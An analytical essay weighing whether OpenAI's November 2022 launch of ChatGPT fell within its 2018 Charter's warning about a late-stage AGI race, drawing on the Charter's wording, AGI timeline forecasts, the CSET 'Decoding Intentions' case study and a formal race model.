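# Did the launch of ChatGPT fall under the OpenAI Charter's warning about AGI races?

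## What the OpenAI Charter says and what OpenAI launched in November 2022

OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, published its Charter, a short statement of principles, in April 2018. In it, OpenAI described how it planned to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that would outperform people at most of their work. It also expressed concern that the late stages of AGI development might become a race without time for safety. On 30 November 2022, the company released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use for free on a website. Within weeks, millions of people were using it. Other technology companies rushed to release their own chatbots, and critics began to judge the launch against the Charter.

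### The text of the Charter

OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and its Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a demanding definition. The systems have to work largely without supervision, and they have to outperform people, not just match them, at most of the work people do for a living. A program that beats everybody at chess and can do nothing else would not qualify. The definition does not require consciousness or humanlike thinking.

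OpenAI's definition of AGI has varied slightly. Its February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which is looser and harder to test. But Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (September 2026) still gave the economic definition as OpenAI's own.

In its mission statement, OpenAI also said it would try to build AGI itself, but would count its mission as fulfilled if its work helped others do so. Only an organisation with an aim like this could sensibly promise to give way to a competitor.

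OpenAI then commits to four principles. Under *broadly distributed benefits*, it promises to use any influence over AGI for the good of all, to avoid uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power, and to keep the interests of its staff and backers from interfering with that goal. Under *long-term safety*, it promises to do the research that would make AGI safe and to get other developers to adopt that research. It also addresses racing under this principle, in three sentences with different purposes.

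The warning is in the opening sentence, where OpenAI expresses concern about "late-stage AGI development becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". A race here means competition in which each developer moves faster, or takes less care, because it fears that others will get ahead. OpenAI was concerned about a race late in AGI development that left too little time for precautions, not about competition as such. It did not say how to tell when the late stage begins or which precautions would be adequate.

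The Charter follows its concern about races with a commitment. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The reasoning is that two developers who are nearly level both have a motive to cut corners, and the motive weakens if one of them drops out and helps the other. The commitment applies only if the other project is ahead of OpenAI, is close to building AGI, and shares OpenAI's regard for safety. OpenAI did not say what it would do if a careless project were ahead, or if OpenAI itself were.

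The last sentence gives an example of when the promise would apply: "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Someone would have to judge that the other project had more than a 50% chance of building AGI within 24 months, but OpenAI didn't say who. It wrote only that a typical triggering condition "might be" this one, and it left the specifics to case-by-case agreements.

The scope of the warning depends largely on the meaning of "therefore". On one reading, the commitment to step aside for a rival is all that OpenAI drew from its worry, so a company that has kept the commitment has fully answered the warning. On another, the worry is an independent reason for action, and stepping aside is only the most dramatic action it could support. The lead-in does not settle the matter. OpenAI formally commits to everything under the four headings, including the warning, but it is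 hard to see what committing to a concern could mean, except giving it some weight in decisions.

Under the principle of *technical leadership*, however, OpenAI held that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal effectively with AGI's impact on society, because policy and safety advocacy would not be enough. It also expected AI to have broad effects on society before AGI arrived, and it meant to lead in the areas that fitted its mission. Staying at the front means competing with other laboratories, so the Charter does not amount to a promise to avoid competition. Under *cooperative orientation*, OpenAI promised to work with other research and policy institutions and to provide public goods. In 2018 that meant publishing most of its research, though it expected safety and security concerns to reduce this later. The Charter gave no rule for cases where leading and cooperating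 conflict.

The Charter's passage on racing did not change between its publication and ChatGPT's launch. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018), which Clark submitted to a US House subcommittee on 18 April 2018 as OpenAI's strategy and communications director, contains the same three sentences as the Internet Archive's copy of OpenAI's website from 7 November 2022, about three weeks before the launch.

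### From nonprofit laboratory to capped-profit company

OpenAI changed a great deal in those years. In April 2018 it was a nonprofit laboratory, and Clark introduced it to Congress by describing its algorithms, its safety research and a system that beat human champions at the video game Dota 2. By March 2019 it had concluded that it needed billions of dollars for computing, and it moved most of its staff into a new "capped-profit" company controlled by the nonprofit's board. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). The cap was high, since a stake of $10 million could return $1 billion. The company said it was "focusing exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". It also repeated that it would merge with a value-aligned organisation to avoid "a competitive race which would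 make it hard to prioritize safety", this time without mentioning a late stage. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. By late 2022 OpenAI was training its models on Microsoft's Azure computing service and selling access to them. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a further investment of several billion dollars, which MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) put at $10 billion.

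### The launch of ChatGPT

When it launched, ChatGPT clearly did not meet the Charter's definition of AGI. OpenAI announced it with a blog post and a single tweet from its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), the team called it a "low-key research preview", and Liam Fedus, who worked on it, recalled that it could not even do arithmetic. In the blog post, OpenAI (2022) warned that the chatbot sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers, that slightly rephrasing a question could change the reply, and that it would sometimes respond to harmful instructions despite efforts to make it refuse. Four years later, Altman called the 2022 version a "bumbling preview", as The Free Press Journal (2026) reported. He had a much better product to sell by then, which gave him a reason to disparage the old one, but the documents from 2022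 support his description.

OpenAI also built the chatbot from an existing language model, one from its GPT-3.5 series, which finished training in early 2022. It adapted the model for conversation using reinforcement learning from human feedback. First, human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate these conversations. Trainers then ranked several replies to the same message from best to worst, and OpenAI used the rankings to build a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate a reply. Finally, OpenAI adjusted the chatbot so that its replies earned higher scores from the reward model. It went through the process several times. OpenAI had used nearly the same method for InstructGPT, a model for following written instructions that it described in January 2022.

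Developers already had access to much of this. OpenAI had for some time sold access to its language models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to a model and receive text back. In the week of the launch, it also gave developers davinci-003, which VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* described as a fuller application of the same feedback method than its predecessor, davinci-002. A programmer with an account could therefore have built something like ChatGPT. On 30 November, OpenAI added tuning for dialogue, a web page with a text box, and free access. Developers could not connect their software to ChatGPT itself until 1 March 2023, according to Search Engine Journal's timeline.

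OpenAI said it released ChatGPT to learn from users' feedback about the model's strengths and weaknesses, especially about harmful outputs that might occur in ordinary use. It ran a contest with prizes of up to $500 in API credits for useful reports. It called the release a step in "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing successively more capable systems and applying the lessons of each to the next. All the risks OpenAI discussed in the post concerned what the chatbot might write. It did not discuss how other developers might react, but a product announcement would be unlikely to cover that, so the omission is weak evidence about what OpenAI's leaders had in mind.

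Accounts of the motive for the launch agree only in part. Nick Turley, ChatGPT's project manager, told the journalist Stephen Witt that it was a "learning demo that we would wind down" before building the real product, and that he had expected it to last a month. That agrees with the blog post. The software developer Simon Willison, drawing on a *New York Times* report, wrote in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* that OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly so that other companies would not upstage it. Both may be true, since a company can want to learn from the public and also want to reach it first. The second motive matters here because acting from fear of being overtaken is part of what makes competition a race. OpenAI did have rivals to fear. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* reported that Google-owned DeepMind had built a comparable chatbot,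 Sparrow, and decided for security reasons not to release it, while Google was trying out another, LaMDA, in a test environment.

ChatGPT's popularity surprised OpenAI. Some employees had bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to a press account quoted by Willison (2023). It passed one million users in about five days, as Fortune (2023) also reported. Figures for the next two months are well known but uncertain. The best known is the Swiss bank UBS's estimate of 100 million monthly users in January, with about 13 million different visitors a day, which Hu (2023) reported in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*. UBS relied on Similarweb, a firm that estimates web traffic from outside. Two people who knew the numbers gave the *New York Times* a lower figure of more than 30 million users and roughly five million visits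 a day, which Willison thought was much more reliable. The daily figures cannot both be right for the same weeks, since 13 million visitors must make at least 13 million visits. Thirty million users in two months is the safer figure, and is still about 300 times the highest guess for the first week. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that about a tenth of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025.

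By the end of February 2023, Google had announced a chatbot called Bard, Microsoft had begun putting OpenAI's technology into its search engine Bing, and Meta had released the LLaMA family of language models to researchers.

### Scope and blame

The first question is whether launching a consumer chatbot in November 2022 fell within the concern that OpenAI stated in its 2018 Charter. ChatGPT could fall within it without being anything like AGI, because the warning is about a stage of development and a kind of competition, and a modest product might help bring on either. The second question is whether OpenAI is more to blame because it had a professed standard, meaning a rule or aim that it publicly claimed to hold itself to. If the launch did some harm by speeding up a race, does OpenAI deserve more blame for it than a company that had never mentioned races?

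People who argue about this case tend to treat four charges as one, though they need different evidence. An example shows the differences. A landlord puts up a notice saying that he is worried about fires in midwinter and therefore promises to let the fire brigade inspect the building whenever it asks. In October he gives every tenant a paraffin heater.

The landlord hasn't broken a commitment, because the brigade never asked. Whether he has acted against his stated concern is open to argument. October is not the depth of winter, but heaters he hands out then will be burning in January. Whether he has done wrong is a separate question, and the notice may have little to do with it. The answer depends on how dangerous the heaters are and what the tenants would have done without them, which might have been to shiver or buy worse ones. If the heaters are dangerous, it would be wrong to hand them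 out even if he had never put a notice in his hallway.

Blame is different because it attaches to the person. Most philosophers think a person's blameworthiness, or how much blame he deserves for an act, depends at least on whether he had enough control over what he did and whether he knew, or should have known, the relevant facts and risks (the epistemic condition). If the manufacturer had hidden a defect that no reasonable check would have found, the landlord has exposed his tenants to danger but deserves little or no blame for it. The notice counts against him because it is evidence that he had thought about fire, and his tenants may well resent the heaters more than if he had never considered it. The question of blame, on a small scale, is whether they have good grounds for the extra resentment or are only irritated by the notice.

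The charge that OpenAI broke a commitment is the easiest to assess. OpenAI would have broken its stop-and-assist commitment only if it had kept competing with a careful rival that was close to building AGI, and it would be hard to name such a rival in November 2022. The other three charges are harder to assess, and they first raise the question of how they can apply to a company, which, unlike a landlord, has no mind.

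An organisation can nonetheless act, in a fairly ordinary sense. When people in its decision-making roles decide something by its procedures, and others carry it out in its name, the organisation has done it, even if no single person intended the whole. The launch of ChatGPT was an act of OpenAI in this sense. OpenAI listed itself as the author of the announcement and thanked more than eighty people underneath. It is harder to establish what a company knew, because knowledge can sit in one part of it and never reach another. According to the account that Willison quoted, many employees who had no direct part in ChatGPT, including some in safety roles, did not notice that it had gone live. Anyone who claims that OpenAI knew of a risk therefore has to show that the knowledge reached the people who made the decision, or that the company should have made sure it did.

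A nonprofit published the Charter, and a capped-profit company that had taken over its staff launched ChatGPT. The company cannot disown the Charter as another organisation's standard, because in 2019 OpenAI made advancing the Charter's aims the new company's primary fiduciary obligation, ahead of its duties to investors.

The first question is whether the Charter's warning covered the launch of ChatGPT, because a professed standard can add to the blame for an act only if it covers that act. If the warning did not cover the launch, OpenAI might still deserve blame for carelessness, but no more than any other company would for releasing the same chatbot in the same month.

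## The case that the launch fell outside the Charter's warning

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that it was concerned about "late-stage AGI development" becoming a race. OpenAI's defenders can argue that a chatbot that could not reliably do arithmetic is unlikely to count as late-stage. The narrow wording also looks deliberate, since OpenAI used a broader term in the Charter's introduction, where it promised to act in humanity's best interests "throughout" AGI's development.

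After the launch, OpenAI still limited the clause to late-stage AGI development. In its February 2023 essay, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it described the Charter's passage on racing as a clause about helping other organisations with safety "instead of racing with them in late-stage AGI development". OpenAI had a reason to stress the limit, since its rivals were by then rushing out their own chatbots. But at least one severe critic accepted the clause in those terms. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about AGI, objected to much of Altman's draft of the essay. He also told Altman it was "really cool" that OpenAI had this clause, as he recounted in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*.

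OpenAI's summary also combines the warning with the stop-and-assist commitment, which supports the narrower reading of the Charter's "therefore". If that reading is right, the launch did not breach the Charter, because in November 2022 OpenAI had no rival that the commitment required it to assist.

The best textual evidence against this defence comes from the same essay. OpenAI listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible downsides of deploying its systems, this time without mentioning a late stage. It wrote that the balance between upsides and downsides could shift, and that it would then change its plans. This implies that it was already weighing the two, so OpenAI seems to have counted racing as a downside of releasing products even in early 2023. Soares complained that the sentence was too vague to understand, and he had a point, since OpenAI did not say how much racing would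 tip the balance. The essay also came after the launch, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI meant in 2018, but OpenAI could evidently worry about a race without first deciding that the late stage had begun.

### What "late-stage" could mean

OpenAI has not defined "late-stage AGI development," and people could reasonably read the phrase in several ways. The late stage could be the last few years before AGI. It could begin when AI systems can already do much of the economically valuable work that the Charter uses to define AGI. Or it could depend on how the time left before AGI compares with the time that safety work needs. If researchers need 15 years to learn how to make AGI safe and AGI is 10 years away, the late stage has already begun under this last reading, even if current chatbots are weak.

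The calendar and capability readings of "late-stage" favour OpenAI. The reading that depends on safety work favours its critics, especially those who start from the warning's purpose, but it risks making "late-stage" redundant, because the same sentence already says "without time for adequate safety precautions". Readers normally prefer an interpretation in which each word adds meaning. But people do repeat themselves in mission statements, so this is only a modest point in OpenAI's favour.

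The readings that favour OpenAI also have a difficulty, because "late" is measured from the end of a process and nobody knows when AGI development will end. Similarly, a man who promises to write his will late in life and dies at 41 was already late in life at 40, but he had no way of knowing it.

The late stage of AGI development may be recognisable only afterwards, and so may AGI's arrival. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" and that people might later see GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was about to launch, as the model that marked its arrival. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. If OpenAI is unsure whether AGI has already arrived, it could hardly have noticed when the late stage began.

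It would be unfair to blame OpenAI for missing a stage that no one could have seen, just as we would not blame the man for dying without a will unless he had symptoms. But if he knew that he could not tell when late life had begun, and he meant his promise, he would have written the will early. Similarly, a warning about a stage that nobody can recognise is useful only if it is applied before that stage seems to have begun. How much earlier OpenAI should have applied it depends on how near AGI seemed in November 2022.

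### The triggering condition in November 2022

The only number in the Charter's passage on racing is the triggering condition, a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Forecasters in 2022 thought the world was far from meeting that condition. In a four-month tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) and 89 experts in various fields updated their answers until 31 October, a month before the launch.

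Hadshar (2023) reported in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that forecasters were asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. The median probability was 1% among superforecasters, 3% among experts and 9% among the five AI specialists who answered. They were not asked about the next two years, but the event cannot be more likely by 2024 than by 2030, so these figures are upper bounds for the shorter period.

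Participants also forecast a less demanding milestone, a single system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer expert questions in many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and quickly learn an old Atari game. The median expert expected it in 2046 and gave it only a 5% chance of arriving before 2029.

Others expected AGI sooner. On the same October day, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, was 2028 for a weak form of AGI and 2040 for a stronger one. In January 2023 the forecasting group Samotsvety, whose members had seen ChatGPT by then, gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030. (Epoch AI, a research institute, listed the group's median date as 2043 in a review of such forecasts.) If the chance was the same each year, 31% by 2030 comes to only about 10% for the first two years. The triggering condition requires a chance of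 more than 50% in that time, and for one careful rival rather than the whole field. None of the forecasts that Hadshar collected comes close to that.

The two years ended in November 2024 without a system that people agreed was AGI. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Altman as predicting that AGI would "probably get developed during this president's term", which began in January 2025, after that period. The outcome can't prove a forecast right, since an event with a 60% chance fails to happen four times in ten. But the forecasts and the outcome agree, and I can find no reading of the triggering condition under which it applied to the launch.

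Critics can accept this and still reply that the two-year test governs only the most drastic step, dropping out to help a competitor. OpenAI must have become concerned about a race some time before the point at which it promised to leave one, or the promise would come too late to do any good. OpenAI did not say how much earlier that concern began.

The forecasts were also unstable. On 24 March 2023, Leong (2023) noted in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* that the site's date for weak AGI was a little over two years away. The date had moved from 2028 to about 2025 in under five months. A median just over two years away means a chance just under 50% within two years, so the Metaculus crowd had almost reached the Charter's threshold less than four months after the launch. The crowd was forecasting when anyone in the world would build something much weaker than the Charter's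 AGI, so its forecast did not come close to meeting the Charter's condition. But a company that waited for forecasters to announce the late stage would have had little notice. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), forecasters generally brought their dates forward in 2023 and 2024, pushed them back in 2025 and brought them forward again in 2026.

### Where the forecasts of 2026 place the launch

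Later forecasts give a better idea of how far along AGI development was in 2022, though they differ by decades. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The median superforecaster expects it in 2047.

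These dates are probably late for the Charter's purposes. The institute's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, whereas the Charter's requires it to outperform people at most valuable work. The panel may also be underestimating the pace. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best AI model could complete software tasks that take a person an hour and a half, with 80% success. The median expert expected that to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but it had already reached 3.1 hours by 8 May.

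The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster progress. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. In August the group moved its dates slightly earlier. It also calculated that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if AI kept progressing at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, its earlier scenario. It now states that its forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, so government action that slowed AI would delay these dates.

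The table shows how much of the time between the Charter's publication in April 2018 and each forecast date had passed when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The AI Futures Project's dates are for an automated coder, which it expects before AGI.

| Forecast or claim | Date | Years after the launch | Share of the wait already over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman's suggestion about Astra (Siegler) | September 2026 | 3.8 | 55% |
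| 75% of the scenario's pace (AI Futures Project) | mid-2027 | 4.6 | 50% |
| Kokotajlo's median, April (AI Futures Project) | mid-2028 | 5.6 | 45% |
| Lifland's median, April (AI Futures Project) | mid-2030 | 7.6 | 38% |
| Experts' 25% date (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2039 | about 17 | 22% |
| Superforecasters' median (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2047 | about 25 | 16% |
| Experts' median (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2050 | about 28 | 14% |

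If the experts' median is right, the launch came near the beginning of AGI development, and calling it late would mean calling almost all of that development late. On the AI Futures Project's dates, it came at or before the midpoint. It falls in the second half only if Astra counts as AGI, and then only just. Even then, the last two years of development began in September 2024, almost two years after the launch. The calendar reading therefore supports OpenAI on every date in the table.

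The safety-work reading depends more on when AGI arrives. Suppose researchers need ten years to prepare. In 2022 they had plenty of time if AGI arrives in 2050, but too little if it arrives in 2030.

### Products before AGI

Another defence is that the warning is about AGI development, while ChatGPT was a new way of using a kind of model that developers could already pay for. Giving people access to such a model through a web page does not bring AGI any closer. In February 2023 OpenAI presented the move from GPT-3, its 2020 language model, to InstructGPT and ChatGPT as an early example of making models more aligned and steerable (easier to direct), which is closer to safety work than to a leap in capability.

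This answer treats the warning as being about capability alone, but a race starts when developers fear that others will get ahead, and an old model in a new product can cause that fear. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI employee, wrote in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* in August 2022 that the release of GPT-3 and the API had led to "somewhat of a competitive spirit" around large language models. This helps OpenAI's case somewhat, because it means that some competition existed before ChatGPT, but it also means that OpenAI had already seen competitors respond to a release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, called ChatGPT a "starting gun" for spending on AI and interest in it, an effect that a release can have without any advance in capability.

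A better argument for OpenAI rests on the Charter's principle of technical leadership, which promises that OpenAI will "strive to lead" even before AGI. The Charter seems to describe two periods. While AGI is still far off, OpenAI competes and tries to lead, but when AGI is close, it may have to stop competing and help another developer. ChatGPT belongs to the earlier period. If the warning applied to ordinary competition over products, it would conflict with OpenAI's promise to lead.

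The two-period reading makes good sense of the Charter and explains why OpenAI put "late-stage" in the warning. But it does not justify every product, because OpenAI wanted the lead in order to deal with AGI's impact on society. In a September 2026 essay, OpenAI gave a similar reason for turning to large amounts of computing power around 2017. It had believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier of research and "influence the impacts of AGI". A laboratory can be at the frontier of research without giving a chatbot to the public, as DeepMind was when it held back Sparrow. OpenAI's defenders would have to add that it needed the public, or the public's money, to stay there. That may well be true, but it depends on OpenAI's circumstances in 2022 rather than on what the Charter says.

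Under OpenAI's case for early release, launching ChatGPT could be read as heeding the warning. In February 2023 OpenAI wrote that it had to keep deploying less powerful systems to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios, because people and institutions could then adapt while the stakes were fairly low. If that works, releasing a weak chatbot early makes a rushed final stage less likely. Soares told Altman that he did not think it would work, because he expected sharp changes that gradual deployment would do little to smooth. But even if OpenAI is right, this reading does not put the launch outside the warning. If early releases affect the late stage, for better or worse, anyone concerned about the late stage has to be concerned about them too.

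### A late stage on a continuum

Most of these arguments depend on at least a rough boundary between the early and late stages of AGI development. OpenAI has since described AGI in a way that seems to remove that boundary. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it used to view the development of AGI as "a discontinuous moment", when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world, but that it now viewed the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems.

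OpenAI's leaders probably held something like this view when they launched ChatGPT. In February 2023 they were already calling the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence", and Hilton had written the previous August that they thought a slow takeoff, a gradual rise to very powerful AI, more likely than their critics did. (In March 2026 he added that many claims in his post no longer held and that OpenAI's leaders had a strong tendency to mislead, so their professed views need some caution.)

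A continuum can still have a late part. The Charter's definition of AGI picks out a region of the continuum, and an AI system can be near that region or far from it even if its boundaries are fuzzy. OpenAI also continues to write as if some stages matter more than others. In its February 2023 essay, it expected the transition to go quickly "in the final stages" and thought that developers might have to slow down together at "critical junctures". In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI asked whether the whole field should slow down as it gets closer to recursive self-improvement, when AI systems can build better AI systems. In its September 2026 essay, OpenAI called the present "a time that calls for extreme caution", which suggests that some other times called for less.

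However, continuous progress can be very fast. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, a single-author reply published by MIRI, points out that forecasters usually call progress continuous when it follows the existing trend, which can be steep. OpenAI expected AGI to start transforming the world within a few years, and it expected the transformed world to be more different from today's than today's is from the world of the 1500s.

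If AI capabilities were improving quickly, ChatGPT's poor arithmetic is weaker evidence that AGI was far away. Suppose, for illustration, that some measure of capability doubles every six months. Two years before it reaches the level of AGI, it is at a sixteenth of that level. AI systems could therefore look weak even when AGI was only two years away. The forecasts, rather than ChatGPT's weakness, suggest that AGI was not that close in 2022.

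OpenAI drew a different lesson from the view that AI progress is continuous. It called the release of ChatGPT "a Rorschach test", in which people who expected a sudden jump saw a setback for safety and people who expected steady progress saw a chance to learn. Mowshowitz replied that the launch mattered mainly for the money and attention it attracted, and that this had little to do with whether progress was continuous. He seems right, because companies can race whether progress is gradual or sudden.

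The continuous view does remove the cut-off. If lateness comes in degrees, concern about it should too. OpenAI accepted something close to this in February 2023, when it wrote that it was becoming "increasingly cautious" as its systems approached AGI. By April 2026 its principles stated that society had to contend with "each successive level of AI capability", as index.vn reported in *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. Those principles no longer mentioned stepping aside. On this view, the warning carried some weight in November 2022, though probably not much, so OpenAI's defenders can argue that the benefits of the launch outweighed it but can't claim that it didn't apply at all.

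Defenders of the launch could instead return to the view that AGI will arrive in a sudden jump, which OpenAI says it used to hold and probably held when it wrote the Charter. On that view, the late stage can be a distinct period, and the launch can fall clearly outside it. But OpenAI also explained that people who expect a jump should treat today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and it gave this as the reason it had at first withheld GPT-2, a much weaker language model than the one behind ChatGPT. The newer view permits the release of weak systems, but it has no clear boundary between the late stage and earlier development. To put the launch wholly outside the warning and treat it as nothing to worry about, a defender therefore has to combine the older view's boundary with the newer view's permission to release.

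## The case that the launch fell within the Charter's warning

Critics of the launch can concede that November 2022 was not a late stage of AGI development and still argue that the Charter's concern was relevant. In the Charter, OpenAI expressed concern about a race without time for adequate safety precautions, and earlier actions can contribute to such a race. If launching ChatGPT was likely to make the final stage more rushed, OpenAI had a reason to hesitate, even with AGI some years away.

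Suppose a mother tells a babysitter she's worried about the baby being wide awake at bedtime, and the babysitter lets the baby nap until six. Six o'clock is not bedtime, so if only the mother's words count, nothing has gone wrong yet. But she mentioned bedtime because that is when the trouble comes, and a long late nap causes it. A babysitter who had thought about why she said it would have woken the baby at four.

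Lawyers have a similar disagreement about statutes. Some follow the words' ordinary meaning, because the legislature agreed only on the words. Others ask what problem the legislature was trying to solve. The usual objection to the second approach is that it lets readers choose the purpose. A reader could give the Charter a very broad purpose, such as making AGI benefit humanity, and OpenAI could then argue that ChatGPT served it by letting the public get used to AI. But OpenAI stated a narrower purpose in the warning itself. It feared that there would not be enough time for precautions, and one can at least ask whether a given act made that more likely.

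The wording of the warning also supports the critics. OpenAI wrote of late-stage development "becoming" a race. "Late-stage" describes when the race would do its damage, but the causes could come earlier, since companies have to hire researchers, buy computers and make promises to investors before they can race. When OpenAI repeated the worry in 2019, it didn't mention a stage. The purpose-based reading therefore fits the text fairly well, but it depends on two factual claims, that the launch would predictably contribute to a race and that the race would last.

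On the purpose-based reading, the launch falls within the warning only if its effects on competition last until AGI is close. If AGI arrives in 2050, as the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects, there will have been time for recessions, new laws and the failure of half the companies involved, and one product launch in 2022 may hardly matter. If AGI arrives around 2030, many of the companies that started racing in 2023 will probably still be racing. This reading therefore gives the critics a case on shorter timelines, where the launch date alone gave them almost none, but their case still depends on when AGI arrives.

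### The CSET case study of ChatGPT and Claude

One of OpenAI's own directors helped write an early version of this criticism. In October 2023 Helen Toner, who had sat on the nonprofit's board since 2021, published *Decoding Intentions* with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown University policy research group where she worked. *Decoding Intentions* examines how governments and companies can make their intentions believable, especially through costly signals, which leave the sender worse off if it backs down. One of its three case studies compares OpenAI with Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI employees founded in 2021.

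The case study starts with the GPT-4 system card, in which OpenAI described the risks of the model it released in March 2023. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought the card had impressed researchers but had done little to persuade anyone else of OpenAI's commitment to safety, mostly because ChatGPT had overshadowed it. They accepted that OpenAI had meant to release ChatGPT fairly quietly. They also noted that many of OpenAI's customers were already using GPT-3.5, and presumed this was why OpenAI had not felt the need to test ChatGPT in as much detail as GPT-4.

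Imbrie, Daniels and Toner objected to the launch's effect on other companies. They wrote that it created a sense of urgency at large technology firms, and that competitors tried to speed up or get around their own safety and ethics reviews. Google set up a "green lane" to get products out faster. They called this "strikingly similar to the race-to-the-bottom dynamics" that OpenAI and others had said they wanted to avoid.

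This argument is close to the purpose-based one because it rests on a comparison between what followed the launch and what OpenAI had said it feared, not on how advanced the chatbot was. It also does not require that OpenAI intended the effect. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* makes the general point that "not all signals are intentional".

But the paper says only that the release "appeared to spur" corner-cutting. That caution is justified, because a resemblance between two races does not mean that one leads to the other. Google hurried its reviews of chatbots and similar products, while OpenAI was worried in 2018 about precautions for AGI. A company could rush the first and still take its time over the second, although there is reason to doubt that it would.

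According to the case study, Anthropic delayed releasing its own chatbot, Claude, until another company had put out a product of similar ability, and gave up possible revenue by waiting. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner took the delay as evidence that Anthropic was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" they associated with ChatGPT, and they thought it made Anthropic's safety commitments more credible.

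Anthropic may have held back Claude out of concern about racing, even though AGI was still years away. If so, it is hard to dismiss the purpose-based reading as something critics invented after ChatGPT became famous. The motive is uncertain, though, since companies also delay products that aren't ready. Anthropic also only avoided going first, and it could release Claude once ChatGPT was out. If every capable laboratory followed the same policy, the waiting would end as soon as the least patient one released a chatbot.

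In an email seen by the *New York Times*, Altman wrote that he had reprimanded Toner over the paper and that it was dangerous to OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he added. Toner answered that it was an academic paper about how hard it is for the public to understand the intentions of the countries and companies developing AI.

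Altman reportedly objected to the paper because of the damage it might do. That objection gives no reason to doubt that ChatGPT had made other companies hurry, though a chief executive can reasonably want a director to raise her criticisms in private.

However, Toner wrote the case study in her job at CSET, and the board had taken no part in the launch, so the case study is not an admission by OpenAI. On the launch itself, she was closer to a well-informed outsider than to a participant. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said in 2024 (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She gave the same account in video testimony in May 2026, according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper.

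Toner may not have been neutral. She told an interviewer in 2024 that after the paper came out, Altman lied to other directors to try to push her off the board, and that the board was by then already talking seriously about firing him. ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup* reported that OpenAI disputed her explanation of the firing. Whoever is right, relations were probably poor when she was writing. That is a reason to check the paper's claims about Google against other evidence, but it doesn't affect whether its comparison with OpenAI's stated fear is fair.

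### A model of an AI race

Developers in a race can end up taking risks that none of them would take alone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a small mathematical model of how this happens. It was written five years before OpenAI published the Charter.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works safely.

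A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with no enmity doesn't mind who builds the AI, while one with full enmity (*e* = 1) considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

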